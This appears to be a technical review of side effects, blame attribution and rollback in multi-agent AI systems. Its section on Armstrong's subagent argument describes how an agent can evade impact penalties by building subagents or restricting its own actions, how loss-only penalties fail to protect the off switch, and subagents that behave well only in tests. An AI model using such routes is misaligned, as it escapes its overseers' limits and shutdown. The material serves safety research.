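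Including everyone in the objective does not remove the conflict. Yang and colleagues trained another assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 of 110 new layouts, the assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. Across all 106, it also lowered the user's reward. Yang and colleagues chose to weight the two equally, and the experiment cannot show whether that was the right choice.

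Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues show how the rule for combining other agents' outcomes changes what an agent does. In their example, an agent plays with a doll and then leaves it for the others, who enter the grid at different places. If the agent is rewarded for the average outcome, it leaves the doll near most of them. If only the worst outcome counts, it puts the doll where the longest walk to it is as short as possible. If the reward counts losses to others but not gains, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would make things worse for one of them.

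Heitzig and Potham's rule lies between the average and the minimum. They measure a person's power I in bits, so that someone who can choose among k goals and attain any of them for certain has log₂ k bits. They then combine people as

A = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where the sum runs over all people and ξ sets how strongly inequality counts. Let ξ be 1 for illustration, and suppose two people can each attain four goals. Each has 2 bits, and A is 1. If one person's goals double to eight and the other's fall to two, the average is still 2 bits but A drops to 0.68. Even if the first person gained unlimited power, A would only approach 1 again and never exceed it. Heitzig and Potham wanted this property, so that no gain for one person could outweigh certain losses to another who had been equally powerful.

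No such rule protects people whom the designer leaves out of the sum. For restoration, an operator would do better to list each affected party's score beside any combined figure, because a small loss spread over fifty employees and locking out one customer call for different responses, even if they produce the same total.

### Armstrong's subagent argument

Penalties based on an agent's own abilities also fail to count the power of a second agent, or subagent, that the agent can build. Stuart Armstrong described this gap in a series of posts in 2020. In the example in *Appendix*, a robot has to get someone or something onto a blue button at the end of a long corridor. Along the corridor are teleporters, and a robot that reaches one can go anywhere from then on. To discourage the robot from gaining this power, its designers penalize any change in how quickly it could get to a red button that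 only a teleporting robot can reach. The robot starts two moves from a teleporter. Without a subagent, it zigzags down the corridor, staying exactly two moves from the nearest teleporter.

If the agent has the materials, however, it can build a subagent without changing that distance. The builder then stands still while the subagent walks to a teleporter and jumps to the blue button. The penalty stays at zero because it depends on what the builder could do if it tried to reach the red button, and the subagent counts only as part of the builder's surroundings. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong describes a more general program for the subagent. If the builder ever tries to reach the red button, the subagent helps or hinders just enough to keep the builder's ability to do so at the expected level. Otherwise the subagent does as it pleases, and this is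 always the case because the builder never tries.

The argument matters for agent groups because delegation is normal in them. A supervising agent may start worker agents without trying to evade anything, but a score that covers only what the supervisor itself can do still omits any power the workers have.

Whether a subagent defeats the penalty depends on the baseline and on whether the penalty is for losing ability or gaining it:

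| What the designers penalize | Stepwise inaction baseline | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Losses of ability | Subagent defeats the penalty | Penalty holds |
| Gains in ability | Subagent defeats the penalty | Subagent mostly defeats the penalty |

The stepwise baseline compares each of the builder's actions with doing nothing. Once the subagent is running, the builder can do nothing forever, so the penalty is zero whatever the subagent does. The builder can also avoid a penalty for building the subagent by programming it to wait two turns, which keeps the builder's own path to the red button clear during that time.

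The inaction baseline compares the actual world with one in which nobody built a subagent, so standing still no longer guarantees a penalty of zero. If the penalty is for losing abilities, a robot that gives its only legs to an independent subagent is penalized because it can no longer reach the red button. It can still build a subagent that obeys it without penalty, because it could order that subagent onto the button and so has lost no ability. A penalty for gaining abilities is easier to avoid. A robot that would be penalized for going near the red button can send a subagent past it instead, as long as the robot cannot order the subagent to stop there. The penalty then rules out only pressing the button and no longer rules out being able to press it.

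Attainable utility penalizes gains in ability as well as losses, while relative reachability penalizes only losses. Armstrong concludes that subagents undermine attainable utility much more than relative reachability, because attainable utility was meant to limit an agent's power. Naiff and Goel likewise find that subagents do not directly break reachability measures. But loss-only penalties did not protect the off switch in tests by Krakovna and colleagues or in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), because avoiding shutdown does not reduce an agent's abilities. So under the inaction baseline, a subagent can mostly evade the penalty that can protect the off switch.

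Turner called the problem "the primary remaining open challenge in impact measurement" in a comment on the first post. He later tried penalizing an agent for becoming better at its own main task, reasoning that a subagent that held the agent back would then defeat the agent's purpose. Armstrong answered that the agent could time the subagent's construction so that its own measured ability stayed constant, and Turner largely agreed. Armstrong also argued more generally that any agent able to restrict its own future actions can lower its measured power, even without a subagent. In one of his examples, a robot that makes itself unable to turn while walking can go straight past the red button without a penalty.

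Even the penalty that holds, relative reachability, protects the robot's ability to restore things rather than people's. A robot with an obedient subagent could lock the staff out of every backup and still score 0, as long as it could order the subagent to open them again. If the penalty measured the staff's ability to restore instead, the lockout would count in full. The operator would also not have to decide what is a subagent, because the staff would have to deal with its effects either way. Armstrong considers that decision very hard, since a builder could achieve some of the same effects by setting a boulder rolling. The operator would still need to know that such boulders and subagents exist and forecast what they will do, and a subagent built to behave well only during tests would make that forecast wrong.

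Another commenter on Armstrong's posts compared the problem to parents whose son breaks a vase. The commenter said that responsibility depends on the son's age and much else, and so doubted that a simple formula could work in complicated settings. Turner replied that simple measures had already worked in complex environments and that responsibility was a distraction. Restoring-party reachability measures what people can still restore, so it does not identify which agent was responsible for what they no longer can.

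## Dividing a joint score among the agents

Relative reachability gives the two cleanup agents a single score of 3/4 for deleting both copies of the file. People who train, diagnose or repair a group of agents may want to know how much of that score to attribute to each agent. Researchers have proposed several rules for dividing a joint result, and they give different results even in this small example.

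### When to divide and when not to

The need to divide a joint score is clearest in training, where an agent learns from the reward it receives. If designers penalize every agent equally for the group's result, an agent that behaved well receives the same penalty as one that caused the loss.

An engineer diagnosing a failure has to decide which agent's instructions or permissions to change. Research on groups of language-model agents often treats this as a search for one culprit. *BLADE* (2026), for example, aims to identify the responsible agent and the step where it made the decisive error. This is difficult even when there is a single culprit. The method proposed in *Who Broke the System?* (2026) did better than four others on one set of failures, but its average accuracy in naming the agent was only somewhat above 50%. In the case of the deleted file, there is no single culprit, since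 either agent could have saved it. The benchmark in *POIROT* (2026) suits such cases better because a diagnosis counts as correct only if it names exactly the agents at fault, however many there are.

Shares are less useful for repair. Suppose both deletions are still waiting to take effect. Cancelling either one saves the file, but an operator can't tell this from a list that gives each agent half the blame. The operator needs to know which sets of actions would be enough to reverse. Shares might still help two companies agree on how to split the bill if each ran one of the agents.

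An operator who is deciding whether to allow a joint action, or telling customers what they have lost, should use the undivided score. Reid and colleagues argue that some failures belong to no single agent. Small shares can also be falsely reassuring. If a hundred agents each delete one of a file's hundred copies, an equal division gives each agent a score of about 0.01, even though the file is gone.

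### Four rules and a lost file

Let v(J) be the loss when only the agents in the set J act. For the file, v is 0 for either agent alone and 3/4 for both. Agent 1 deletes its copy first. The four rules are well known, and the file is used here to illustrate them.

| Rule | An agent's share | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated scoring | The loss if only this agent acts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
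| Removing one agent at a time | The joint loss minus the loss without this agent | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/2 |
| Stepwise scoring | The loss added at the moment this agent acts | 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Shapley value | The loss this agent adds, averaged over all orders | 3/8 | 3/8 | 3/4 |

Isolated scoring misses the whole loss because the loss is entirely an interaction effect. Removing one agent at a time measures how much of the loss each agent could have prevented by holding back. Either agent could have prevented all of it, so the shares add up to twice the actual loss. Stepwise scoring gets the total right but assigns it all to agent 2, and it would have assigned it all to agent 1 if the deletions had happened in the opposite order.

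Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in the early 1950s as a way to divide the gains or costs of a group that works together. It averages the stepwise result over every order in which the agents could have acted. For n agents, the share of agent i is

φᵢ = Σ [|J|! × (n − |J| − 1)! / n!] × [v(J ∪ {i}) − v(J)]

where the sum runs over all sets J that do not contain i, and |J| is the number of agents in J. With two agents, each order has a weight of 1/2. Agent 1 adds 0 if it goes first and 3/4 if it goes second, so its share is 3/8.

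Removing one agent at a time can also assign too little. Suppose any two parts of a three-part key can open an archive, and three agents each delete one part, causing a loss of 1. If one agent had not deleted its part, only that part would have remained and the archive would still be locked, so each agent's share is 0. The Shapley value assigns 1/3 to each agent, and stepwise scoring assigns the full loss to the second agent to act.

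*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) shows both errors in a simulation. Four agents moved through a graph with an upper and a lower level, and the group earned a reward at each step if at least m of them chose the lower level. All four always chose the upper level. Each agent was blamed for the amount the group would have gained if that agent alone had switched to its best policy. With m = 1, any agent could have earned the reward by itself, and the total blame exceeded the group's shortfall. With m = 2, no agent could have earned it alone, so none received any blame. When blame was assigned by the Shapley value instead, it added up to exactly the shortfall in every case.

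### Shares that add up and shares that deter

A rule whose penalties add up to more than the group's loss can still be the better one for training. Suppose each deletion saves storage worth 0.5 on the same scale as the loss. If one agent deletes its copy, the group gains 0.5. If both do, the group saves 1 but loses 0.75, for a net gain of only 0.25. An agent that expects the other to delete should therefore keep its copy. With a Shapley penalty of 0.375, it would still gain 0.125 by deleting. With a penalty of 0.75 for the whole preventable loss, it would lose 0.25 by deleting, so it keeps its copy.

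Designers of multi-agent training have long used this second kind of penalty in the form of difference rewards. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017) writes the difference reward of agent i, in slightly different notation, as

Dᵢ = R(s, a) − R(s, (a₋ᵢ, cᵢ))

where R is the group's reward, a is the joint action, a₋ᵢ is what everyone else did, and cᵢ is a default action that replaces agent i's own. The subtracted term is the same whatever agent i does. Any change in its action that raises Dᵢ must therefore raise the group's reward by the same amount, a property that *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) also relies on. Each agent needs its own simulation of what would have happened with the default action.

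The Shapley value can assign an agent more blame when the agent improves. In another test by Triantafyllou and colleagues, one agent steered through a grid where some squares carried penalties, and a second agent could override it by taking a penalty. The second agent planned its overrides using a model of the first, and it did best when that model was correct. Removing one agent at a time gave the second agent the least blame at that point, but the Shapley value did not.

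Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no rule for dividing blame can have all four of these properties: the shares add up to the total, agents that contribute equally get equal shares, agents that contribute nothing get nothing, and an agent never gets more blame for switching to a policy that is at least as good for the group. A designer who wants agents to stop deleting each other's backups can give up the first property, but a company that wants to split a bill will probably insist on it.

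### What it means to leave an agent out

Every rule except stepwise scoring compares what happened with a case in which some agents did not act, so the evaluator must specify what those agents would have done instead. For a cleanup agent, the obvious choice is "nothing", but "make a backup, then delete" might be a fairer standard. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* calls the choice of default action problematic and describes an alternative that compares the agent's action with the average result of its current policy. That comparison can help in training but misleads in diagnosis. If agent 1 deletes its copy 90% of the time, its average loss, given that agent 2 deletes, is already 0.675. Its share for the actual deletion is only 0.075, because it usually deletes.

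*AUDITA* (2026) describes a method for auditing incidents that involve several agents. An investigator compares an agent with a declared reference policy, such as the vendor's own agent running on a clean prompt. The findings change with the reference and are valid only for the one chosen.

Leaving an agent out may also change what the others do. In the refund case, the email and accounting agents both acted on the refund, so without the refund agent they would have had nothing to report or record. If an investigator deletes the refund from the log and changes nothing else, the log still shows the email going out. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by tracing the part of an action's effect that spreads through other agents and dividing that part among them with the Shapley value.

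*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) edits the log instead, which is simpler. It presents SHARP, a method for training a planning agent and its workers. The paper calls SHARP Shapley-based, but the formula removes one worker at a time. It masks that worker's part of the finished record, keeps everyone else's, and subtracts the resulting score from the original. SHARP averaged 32.6 on four question-answering benchmarks, compared with 30.8 for the best competing method, although its reward also has other components. The planner's credit in this part of the reward is an average over its workers, with negative values set to 0. This part would therefore not penalize a planner that told two workers to delete the two copies.

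*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) proves that subtracting the reward the group would get without an agent does not bias that agent's training if this reward doesn't depend on what the agent did in the current run. A reward estimated from a log edited to mask the agent may violate this condition, since the other agents' messages can still reflect what the masked agent told them.

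Whether an agent can be to blame for standing by is a further choice. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, combine the Shapley value with the assumption that agents outside the set J do everything they can to prevent the bad outcome. In their example, two vehicles approach a snowy junction and neither brakes, so they crash. Had they braked, vehicle 1 would have failed to stop with a probability of 0.2 and vehicle 2 with a probability of 0.6. The values of v are therefore 1 for both vehicles, 0.6 for vehicle 1 alone (vehicle 2 brakes but may slide), 0.2 for vehicle 2 alone, and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for neither. The shares are

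φ₁ = ½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64

φ₂ = ½ × (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24

Vehicle 1 gets the larger share because it had the better chance of stopping. The shares add up to 0.88 rather than 1 because the remaining 0.12 was unavoidable.

Suppose a backup agent could have blocked the deletion of the file but stayed idle. If "left out" means doing nothing, the backup's Shapley share is 0. Under Mu and Najib's assumption, the loss requires all three agents to behave as they did, so each gets a third of the loss, or 1/4. The right share depends on whether blocking such deletions was the backup agent's job, which no formula can determine.

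The Shapley value also takes a lot of computation. Mu and Najib show that it can be calculated with modest memory, but their procedure still goes through every subset of agents. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, considers even sampling estimates intractable for industrial-size teams. The calculation becomes much smaller if an operator can show that most agents had no effect on the loss. Those agents' shares are 0, and leaving them out doesn't change anyone else's share. If only two of a hundred agents touched the copies, the calculation needs only four subsets.

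### A model of side effects that agents cause together

Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, study side effects that occur when agents act together but are absent or negligible when each acts alone. In their main example, warehouse robots carry shelves to a counter and back. One robot with a large shelf can pass through a narrow corridor without bothering anyone, but several at once block it for workers.

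Their model is a Markov decision process with many agents and two objectives. The main objective is for each agent to complete its task. An agent's next state and task reward depend only on its own state and action, so each agent can plan its task alone. The second objective is to avoid side effects, for which the whole group receives one joint penalty. The agents do not know beforehand what causes the penalty, and the task always takes priority over avoiding it.

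The two deletions fit this description, but rebuilding a copy does not. Whether an agent can rebuild copy A depends on what the other agent has done to copy B, so the agent's next state no longer depends only on its own state and action. The model can therefore represent how a group causes a loss more easily than how it might recover from one.

### How RECON assigns blame

Rustagi and Saisubramanian's algorithm for dividing the penalty is called RECON, short for Reward Estimation using Counterfactual Neighbors. The full procedure has four steps:

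1. Each agent plans its own task and ignores side effects.
2. A central monitor calculates the joint penalty for the combined plans.
3. If the penalty exceeds a set tolerance, RECON divides it into a share of blame for each agent.
4. The agents plan again, with their blame as a personal penalty that ranks below the task.

To work out an agent's blame in a state s, RECON compares s with its counterfactual neighbours for that agent. These are states that the group could have reached and that differ from s only in shared features under the agent's control, such as the size of the shelf it is carrying. The robot's location stays the same, since moving it would reveal nothing about the effect of carrying a large shelf. The blame Bᵢ of agent i is

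Bᵢ(s) = R(s) × bᵢ(s) / Σⱼ bⱼ(s)

bᵢ(s) = ½ × [R* + ε + R(s) − min R(s′)]

where R(s) is the joint penalty, R* is the largest penalty possible in any state, the minimum is over the agent's counterfactual neighbours s′, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The difference R(s) − min R(s′) is the amount of penalty the agent could have avoided. Adding R* keeps the blame from becoming negative or exceeding the joint penalty.

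### A test with an uninvolved agent

A simple check, not taken from the paper, is to add a third agent with no influence on the file. We take the joint score of 3/4 as the penalty, assume it is also the maximum, and ignore ε.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 (uninvolved) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest penalty the agent could have achieved | 0 | 0 | 3/4 |
| bᵢ | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/8 |
| RECON's blame | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
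| Shapley value | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 |

The third agent receives a fifth of the blame for a loss it could neither cause nor prevent, because the R* in the formula gives every agent a positive bᵢ, even if it could have avoided nothing. Rustagi and Saisubramanian claim only that agents already doing their best receive less penalty than others, which is true here. But the error grows as the group grows. With 98 uninvolved agents, the two that deleted the copies would together receive about 4% of the blame.

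The ranking is still correct, since each agent that deleted a copy gets twice as much blame as each uninvolved one. An operator could therefore use RECON to decide which agents should change their plans first, but not how much each should pay. The difference in blame between involved and uninvolved agents can also be small. If ten robots block a corridor, which is the worst case, and the penalty is the logarithm of the number of robots plus one, removing one robot lowers the penalty only from log 11 to log 10. A robot in the corridor therefore gets about 4% more blame than a robot elsewhere.

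Dropping R* would correct the file example, changing the shares to 3/8, 3/8 and 0. But it would fail for the three-part key, because no single agent could have reduced the loss, so every bᵢ would be 0. With R*, RECON divides that loss equally among everyone present, so a fourth, uninvolved agent would get 1/4, the same share as each agent that deleted the key.

### Results from 2024

Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested RECON in three simulated settings, with five layouts of each. Underwater robots collected chemical samples near coral, kitchen robots made soup near rubbish bins, and warehouse robots moved shelves. The joint penalty rose with the logarithm of the number of robots involved.

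They compared RECON with agents that ignored side effects, with a version of difference rewards, and with a version of the considerate rewards of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues. They also tested two extended versions of RECON, which use machine learning to estimate blame in states that the original plans never reached. Without these estimates, agents that change their plans can cause new side effects that have no blame calculated for them. One of these versions also learned from the counterfactual neighbours.

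All three versions of RECON produced lower penalties than the other methods, with half of the agents changing their plans. But the comparison with difference rewards may be uneven, because the formula printed for that method subtracts the highest penalty among an agent's neighbours, while RECON subtracts the lowest. The difference rewards formula therefore doesn't measure how much of the penalty the agent could have avoided.

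With 100 agents, RECON took an average of 4 minutes for the underwater setting, 12 for the warehouse and 205 for the kitchen. Difference rewards took 3, 10 and 174 minutes. In a trial with two real robots on a map where they could not avoid side effects entirely, the share of states with side effects was:

| Method | States with side effects |
|---|---|
| Ignoring side effects | 40.3% |
| Difference rewards | 38.9% |
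| Considerate rewards | 46.8% |
| Extended RECON, with counterfactual neighbours | 10.3% |

Rustagi and Saisubramanian presented the work at the robotics conference ICRA in 2025, and there seems to have been no direct follow-up since. Most newer work on dividing responsibility covers either language-model agents, as SHARP does, or formal theory.

### Side effects and irreversibility

RECON can divide the penalty for joint effects only if that penalty is already defined. Rustagi and Saisubramanian assume that the central monitor has this penalty function, either written by designers or learned from human feedback. In the shop's refund case, somebody would have had to realise in advance that refunding the order and also removing it from the review list is worse than doing either alone. RECON could then have divided the penalty between the agents, but it could not have discovered the problem.

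The penalty also measures how undesirable a state is, regardless of whether anyone can undo it. The same kind of formula penalizes a blocked corridor, which is clear again once the robots leave, and damaged coral, which may never recover. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) lists reversibility as only one of seven properties in which side effects differ. Others include severity and frequency.

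A designer could use relative reachability as the penalty function, as in the test with the third agent. RECON would then divide a measure of irreversibility among the agents. The hard part would be calculating reachability for every relevant state and its neighbours, which the designer would have to do first.

Giving the task priority is also risky when a loss is permanent. If the two cleanup agents are assigned to delete the copies and may not sacrifice any task reward, they will delete them no matter how much blame they receive. Saisubramanian and colleagues warn that an earlier single-agent method with the same order of priorities is unsuitable for safety-critical side effects.

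## Checkpoints, rollback and compensation in shared software

To reverse a joint action, an operator needs either a checkpoint to return to or a way to undo or offset each recorded action. Engineers developed both techniques for ordinary programs long before language models. They are harder to use with agents because other agents and people keep working in the same systems, and because an agent that tries again rarely repeats its first attempt exactly.

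### Consistent snapshots

Suppose a purchasing agent keeps a list of orders and a warehouse agent keeps a list of expected deliveries. The operator saves the first list at 12:00 and the second at 12:01. Between the two saves, the purchasing agent orders 50 lamps and tells the warehouse agent to expect them. The saved warehouse list includes the lamps, but the saved order list does not. If the operator restores both lists, the purchasing agent may order the lamps again.

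A snapshot of several agents or programs is consistent if every message it shows as received is also shown as sent. A message that has been sent but not yet received causes no problem as long as the snapshot also saves the message.

K. Mani Chandy and Leslie Lamport described in *Distributed snapshots* (1985) how to take a consistent snapshot without stopping the system. One program saves its own state and sends a marker to every program it writes to. A program that receives its first marker saves its state and sends markers in the same way. It then saves any message that arrives on another connection before that connection's marker. The method works if messages on each connection arrive in the order they were sent. The saved state may never have existed at any single moment, but the system could have passed through it on the way from its state at the start of the snapshot to its state at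 the end.

Shared software seldom meets the conditions for this method, because a file server or a payment company does not pass on markers. An operator can approximate the method by pausing the agents between tool calls and saving everything it controls. This includes files, databases and each agent's context, since an agent's plans depend on what it has read.

### Rewinding one agent and its files

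*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, tested with single agents, that saves an agent's context and working folder together each time the agent makes a decision. When the agent is stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint and writes a summary of what went wrong. The system restores the files and context from that checkpoint, adds the summary and lets the agent continue. The system cannot undo network requests, calls to outside services or changes in running programs.

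On 82 long engineering tasks, an agent using GPT-5.4 succeeded in 62.2% without rewinding and in 87.8% with it. Zhuang and colleagues then removed one part of the system at a time:

| What the system restores or adds | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Files, context and summary | 87.8% |
| Files and summary, but not the context | 65.9% |
| Files and context, but no summary | 51.2% |
| Context and summary, but not the files | 43.9% |
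| Nothing (no rewinding) | 62.2% |

Rewinding an agent's context without restoring its files led to worse performance than not rewinding at all. The abandoned changes were still in the folder, but the restored context no longer included the steps that had made them.

The choice of checkpoint also matters. In one task, an agent had to repair a library for astronomical image files and then build a catalogue, leaving six deliberately damaged test files untouched. It repaired the library but ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the six files. An agent that carried on made new damaged files, but their contents did not match the originals. An agent that restarted from the beginning recovered the originals each time but lost the library repairs, and it failed in all 26 attempts. The agent with AgentRewind returned to the point before the catalogue program ran, keeping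 both the repairs and the original files, and completed the task.

Each of these agents had a folder to itself, so the results don't show what a rewind would do to files that another agent had changed in the meantime.

### The domino effect

If agents save checkpoints separately, rolling one back to its latest checkpoint can force others to roll back too. Computer scientists have called this the domino effect since the 1970s.

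Suppose agents A and B start at 9:00. B saves its state at 9:10 and 9:30, and A at 9:20 and 9:40. They also take turns sending each other messages that the recipient relies on, one every ten minutes, starting with A at 9:05. At 9:50 the operator finds a mistake in A's recent work and restores A to its 9:40 state.

| Agent | Returns to | Message this withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9:40 | A's message of 9:45 |
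| B | 9:30 | B's message of 9:35 |
| A | 9:20 | A's message of 9:25 |
| B | 9:10 | B's message of 9:15 |
| A | 9:00 | A's message of 9:05 |
| B | 9:00 | None |

Both agents lose everything they have done, although A made its mistake in the last ten minutes. If they had saved a consistent snapshot together at 9:40, both could have returned to it.

In shared software, the chain of dependence can run through files instead of messages. An agent that has read another agent's edit depends on that edit.

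Another traditional protection is to log every message, so that a restored program can replay them and reach the same state. This assumes that the program behaves the same way the second time. Language models often don't, even at settings meant to remove randomness, because rounding differences in the hardware can change the output. For the part of the work it keeps, AgentRewind avoids this problem by reusing the model's logged outputs instead of generating new ones.

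### Effects outside every checkpoint

An operator cannot undo a message to a customer or a bank by restoring its own systems. Researchers call this the output commit problem, and Robert Strom and Shaula Yemini's *Optimistic Recovery in Distributed Systems* (1985) is an early treatment of it. The usual solution is to delay the message until the system is guaranteed never to roll back to a point before the message was sent.

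Without such a delay, restoring an agent can leave the outside effect in place and then cause a second one. Payment services commonly use reference numbers to detect and ignore repeated requests, but a restored agent writes its request anew and may choose a new number, so the service treats it as a new payment. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ACRFence* with a coding agent and a simulated bank. The payment went through twice in all 10 trials in which the framework restored the agent after the transfer, and in none of 10 trials without a restore. Ten trials in one simulated setting show that this can happen, but not how often it causes losses in practice.

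A restored agent can also hold a single-use approval that it doesn't remember using. In the tests, a service that checked only whether the approval was genuine accepted it again, while a service that kept its own list of used approvals refused it. So the list of payments made and approvals used has to survive a rollback, preferably by being stored outside the agent's checkpoint.

Zheng and colleagues propose keeping such a list and, after a restore, having a language model compare each new call with it. If the call repeats an earlier one, the agent would receive the earlier response and the call would not run again. If it differs in substance, the system would block it until someone explicitly starts a new branch of work. They have not built this system, and they acknowledge that the comparing model could make mistakes.

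They also collected at least 45 problem reports about 12 agent frameworks, the software that developers use to build and run agents. In ten of the frameworks, something ran or arrived twice. For example, CrewAI sent emails again, retries in n8n charged customers repeatedly, and parallel agents in OpenHands made repeated commits. Rewinding in Google's ADK did not undo changes to outside systems, as its documentation warns. In the code editor Cursor, undoing one agent's work also reverted the work of unrelated agents. None of the 12 guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once. The reports come from forums, issue trackers and documentation, so they show that the problems exist but not how common they are. Developers may have fixed some since.

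Researchers have also studied recovery relatively little. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) classified 435 works related to agents that keep information from one task to the next. It found more work on storing and retrieving that information than on governing or recovering it, and it calls rollback "the rarest capability".

### Sagas

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a way to handle long jobs in *Sagas* (1987). A saga divides the job into steps T₁ to T_n, each of which takes effect immediately, and pairs each step with a compensating action C. If the job fails after step j, the system runs the compensating actions in reverse order, so the full history is either

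T₁, T₂, …, T_n

or

T₁, …, T_j, C_j, …, C₁

Because a saga commits each step as it finishes, it does not lock data for the whole job, but others can see and use the intermediate results. Suppose a travel-booking agent reserves a flight and a hotel and then fails to find a car. It can release the flight and cancel the hotel for a fee. If a second agent has meanwhile booked a restaurant near the hotel, the saga has no compensating action for that booking. If the first agent has already emailed the traveller a confirmation, no action can recall the email.

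### Atomix

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, combine compensation with the older idea of holding output back. Their system sorts the effects of tool calls into three main classes and treats each differently:

- It delays changes that it can keep in a buffer, such as writes to local files, and discards them if the job fails.
- It lets reversible changes, such as a refundable reservation, happen at once and compensates for them if the job fails.
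- It holds irreversible calls, such as emails, and tells the agent that they are in a queue. They go out only when the job commits.

Before a job can commit, the program that coordinates the agents must declare it complete, which fixes the list of everything the job has read or changed. Atomix then waits until all earlier work on the same resources has finished. For example, if agent 1 is still changing a booking that agent 2 wants to confirm by email, Atomix holds the email. If agent 1's change means that agent 2 has read outdated information, agent 2's job aborts without sending the email and starts again. Jobs that touch other bookings don't have to wait.

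Mohammadi and colleagues tested the third class by running jobs that failed before they were due to send an email. They ran 100 trials for each of five causes of failure.

| Method | Emails that should not have gone out, of 500 |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
| Reserving first and confirming later | 0 |
| Locks with a log and rollback | 0 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and trying again | 200 |
| Saga compensation | 400 |
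| No protection | 500 |
| Atomix with the email labelled as reversible | 300 |

Every method also delivered all 500 intended emails. The two other methods without leaks needed 50 and 30 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix. The last row shows how much the result depends on the label.

When faults affected 30% of tool calls in simulated shop tasks, an agent with Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks without leaving errors behind. Restoring a checkpoint and retrying completed 16, and six other methods completed at most two each. Atomix therefore has no demonstrated advantage over checkpoints in recovering from ordinary faults, but the two differ in which effects reach the outside world.

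In a combined test, four agents worked on two disputed orders and had to send confirmations while faults occurred. With faults in 10% of calls, 84% of runs with Atomix had no errors, compared with 67% of runs without protection. With faults in 30% of calls, the figures were 65% and 17%. Three other methods came within five percentage points of Atomix at both rates, but one made agents wait about a tenth of a second, one rejected conflicting work, and one needed more code for each tool.

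Atomix's design has some limits. If two irreversible calls belong to the same job, Atomix has to release them one after the other, and if the second fails, it can only record that the first was released. Outsiders can also see a reversible change and act on it before the job commits. The people who connect a tool must also list correctly what it touches. In tests with lists that were too narrow, agents broke the rules of the task in 66 of 200 cases.

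### Cordon

In *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the agent works on a shadow copy of the files, so its changes stay invisible to everyone else, and its outgoing messages wait in an outbox. Cordon also records which sources the agent derived each result from. When the task is done, the system checks the work as a whole, then either applies the file changes and sends the messages or discards both.

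Checking the whole task can reveal problems that no single call shows. In one example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them, and prepares a message to the on-call staff. Each step is normal, but the message may disclose the key.

Chen and colleagues built 45 workflows with risks of this kind. Without protection, the agent caused the harmful effect in all 45. Imitations of existing defences stopped 14, noticed 5 only afterwards and missed 26, while Cordon stopped all 45. The team designed the workflows around the risks that Cordon checks for, so the result is weak evidence of how well it handles risks that no rule covers. When people approved every held action, the average task took 31.4 seconds instead of 25.6.

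The rollback test is more relevant to restoration. It consisted of five failed steps, each tried three times, after which the task had to continue.

| Recovery method | Typical time for the rollback | Typical number of differences left | Tasks that could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git's restore command | 11 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git's reset command | 12 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
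| Git's reset and clean commands | 22 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

Git's restore and reset commands do not change files that Git has never tracked. Adding the clean command removes those files, but in one of the five cases the failed step had changed a file's permissions, which Git did not put back. A checkpoint of a shared folder therefore has to include untracked files and permissions as well as the contents of tracked files.

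This test counts every difference from the old state as a leftover, including a colleague's useful edit, so a method that erased the edit would score better than one that kept it.

If Cordon crashes while sending a message, it resends the message only if there is evidence that the first attempt failed, because the message may already have gone out. Otherwise it passes the case on for people to check or compensate. Cordon also flags a command for manual review if a crash interrupts it partway, because it cannot determine how far the command got.

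### CoAgent

Cordon's method requires state that the agent can change in private. A live cluster or a customer database often can't be copied for each agent, so changes to it take effect as soon as the agent makes them. CoAgent is designed for this case. It gives agents a fixed order, notifies them of conflicts, and relies on undo steps that exist before the action runs.

Each tool that changes something includes its own undo step and a way to save what that step will need. Before running a command that deletes a database, the tool has to copy the whole database, because nobody could reconstruct it afterwards.

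CoAgent uses these undo steps when changes arrive in the wrong order. Suppose agent 1's change should come before agent 2's, but agent 2 has already added 10 to a stock count of 60 when agent 1 sets the count to 100. CoAgent takes back the 10, sets the count to 100 and adds the 10 again. The total is 110, the same as if the agents had acted in the right order. If agent 2 had instead set the count to 50, CoAgent would record agent 1's change without applying it, because agent 2's value would have replaced it.

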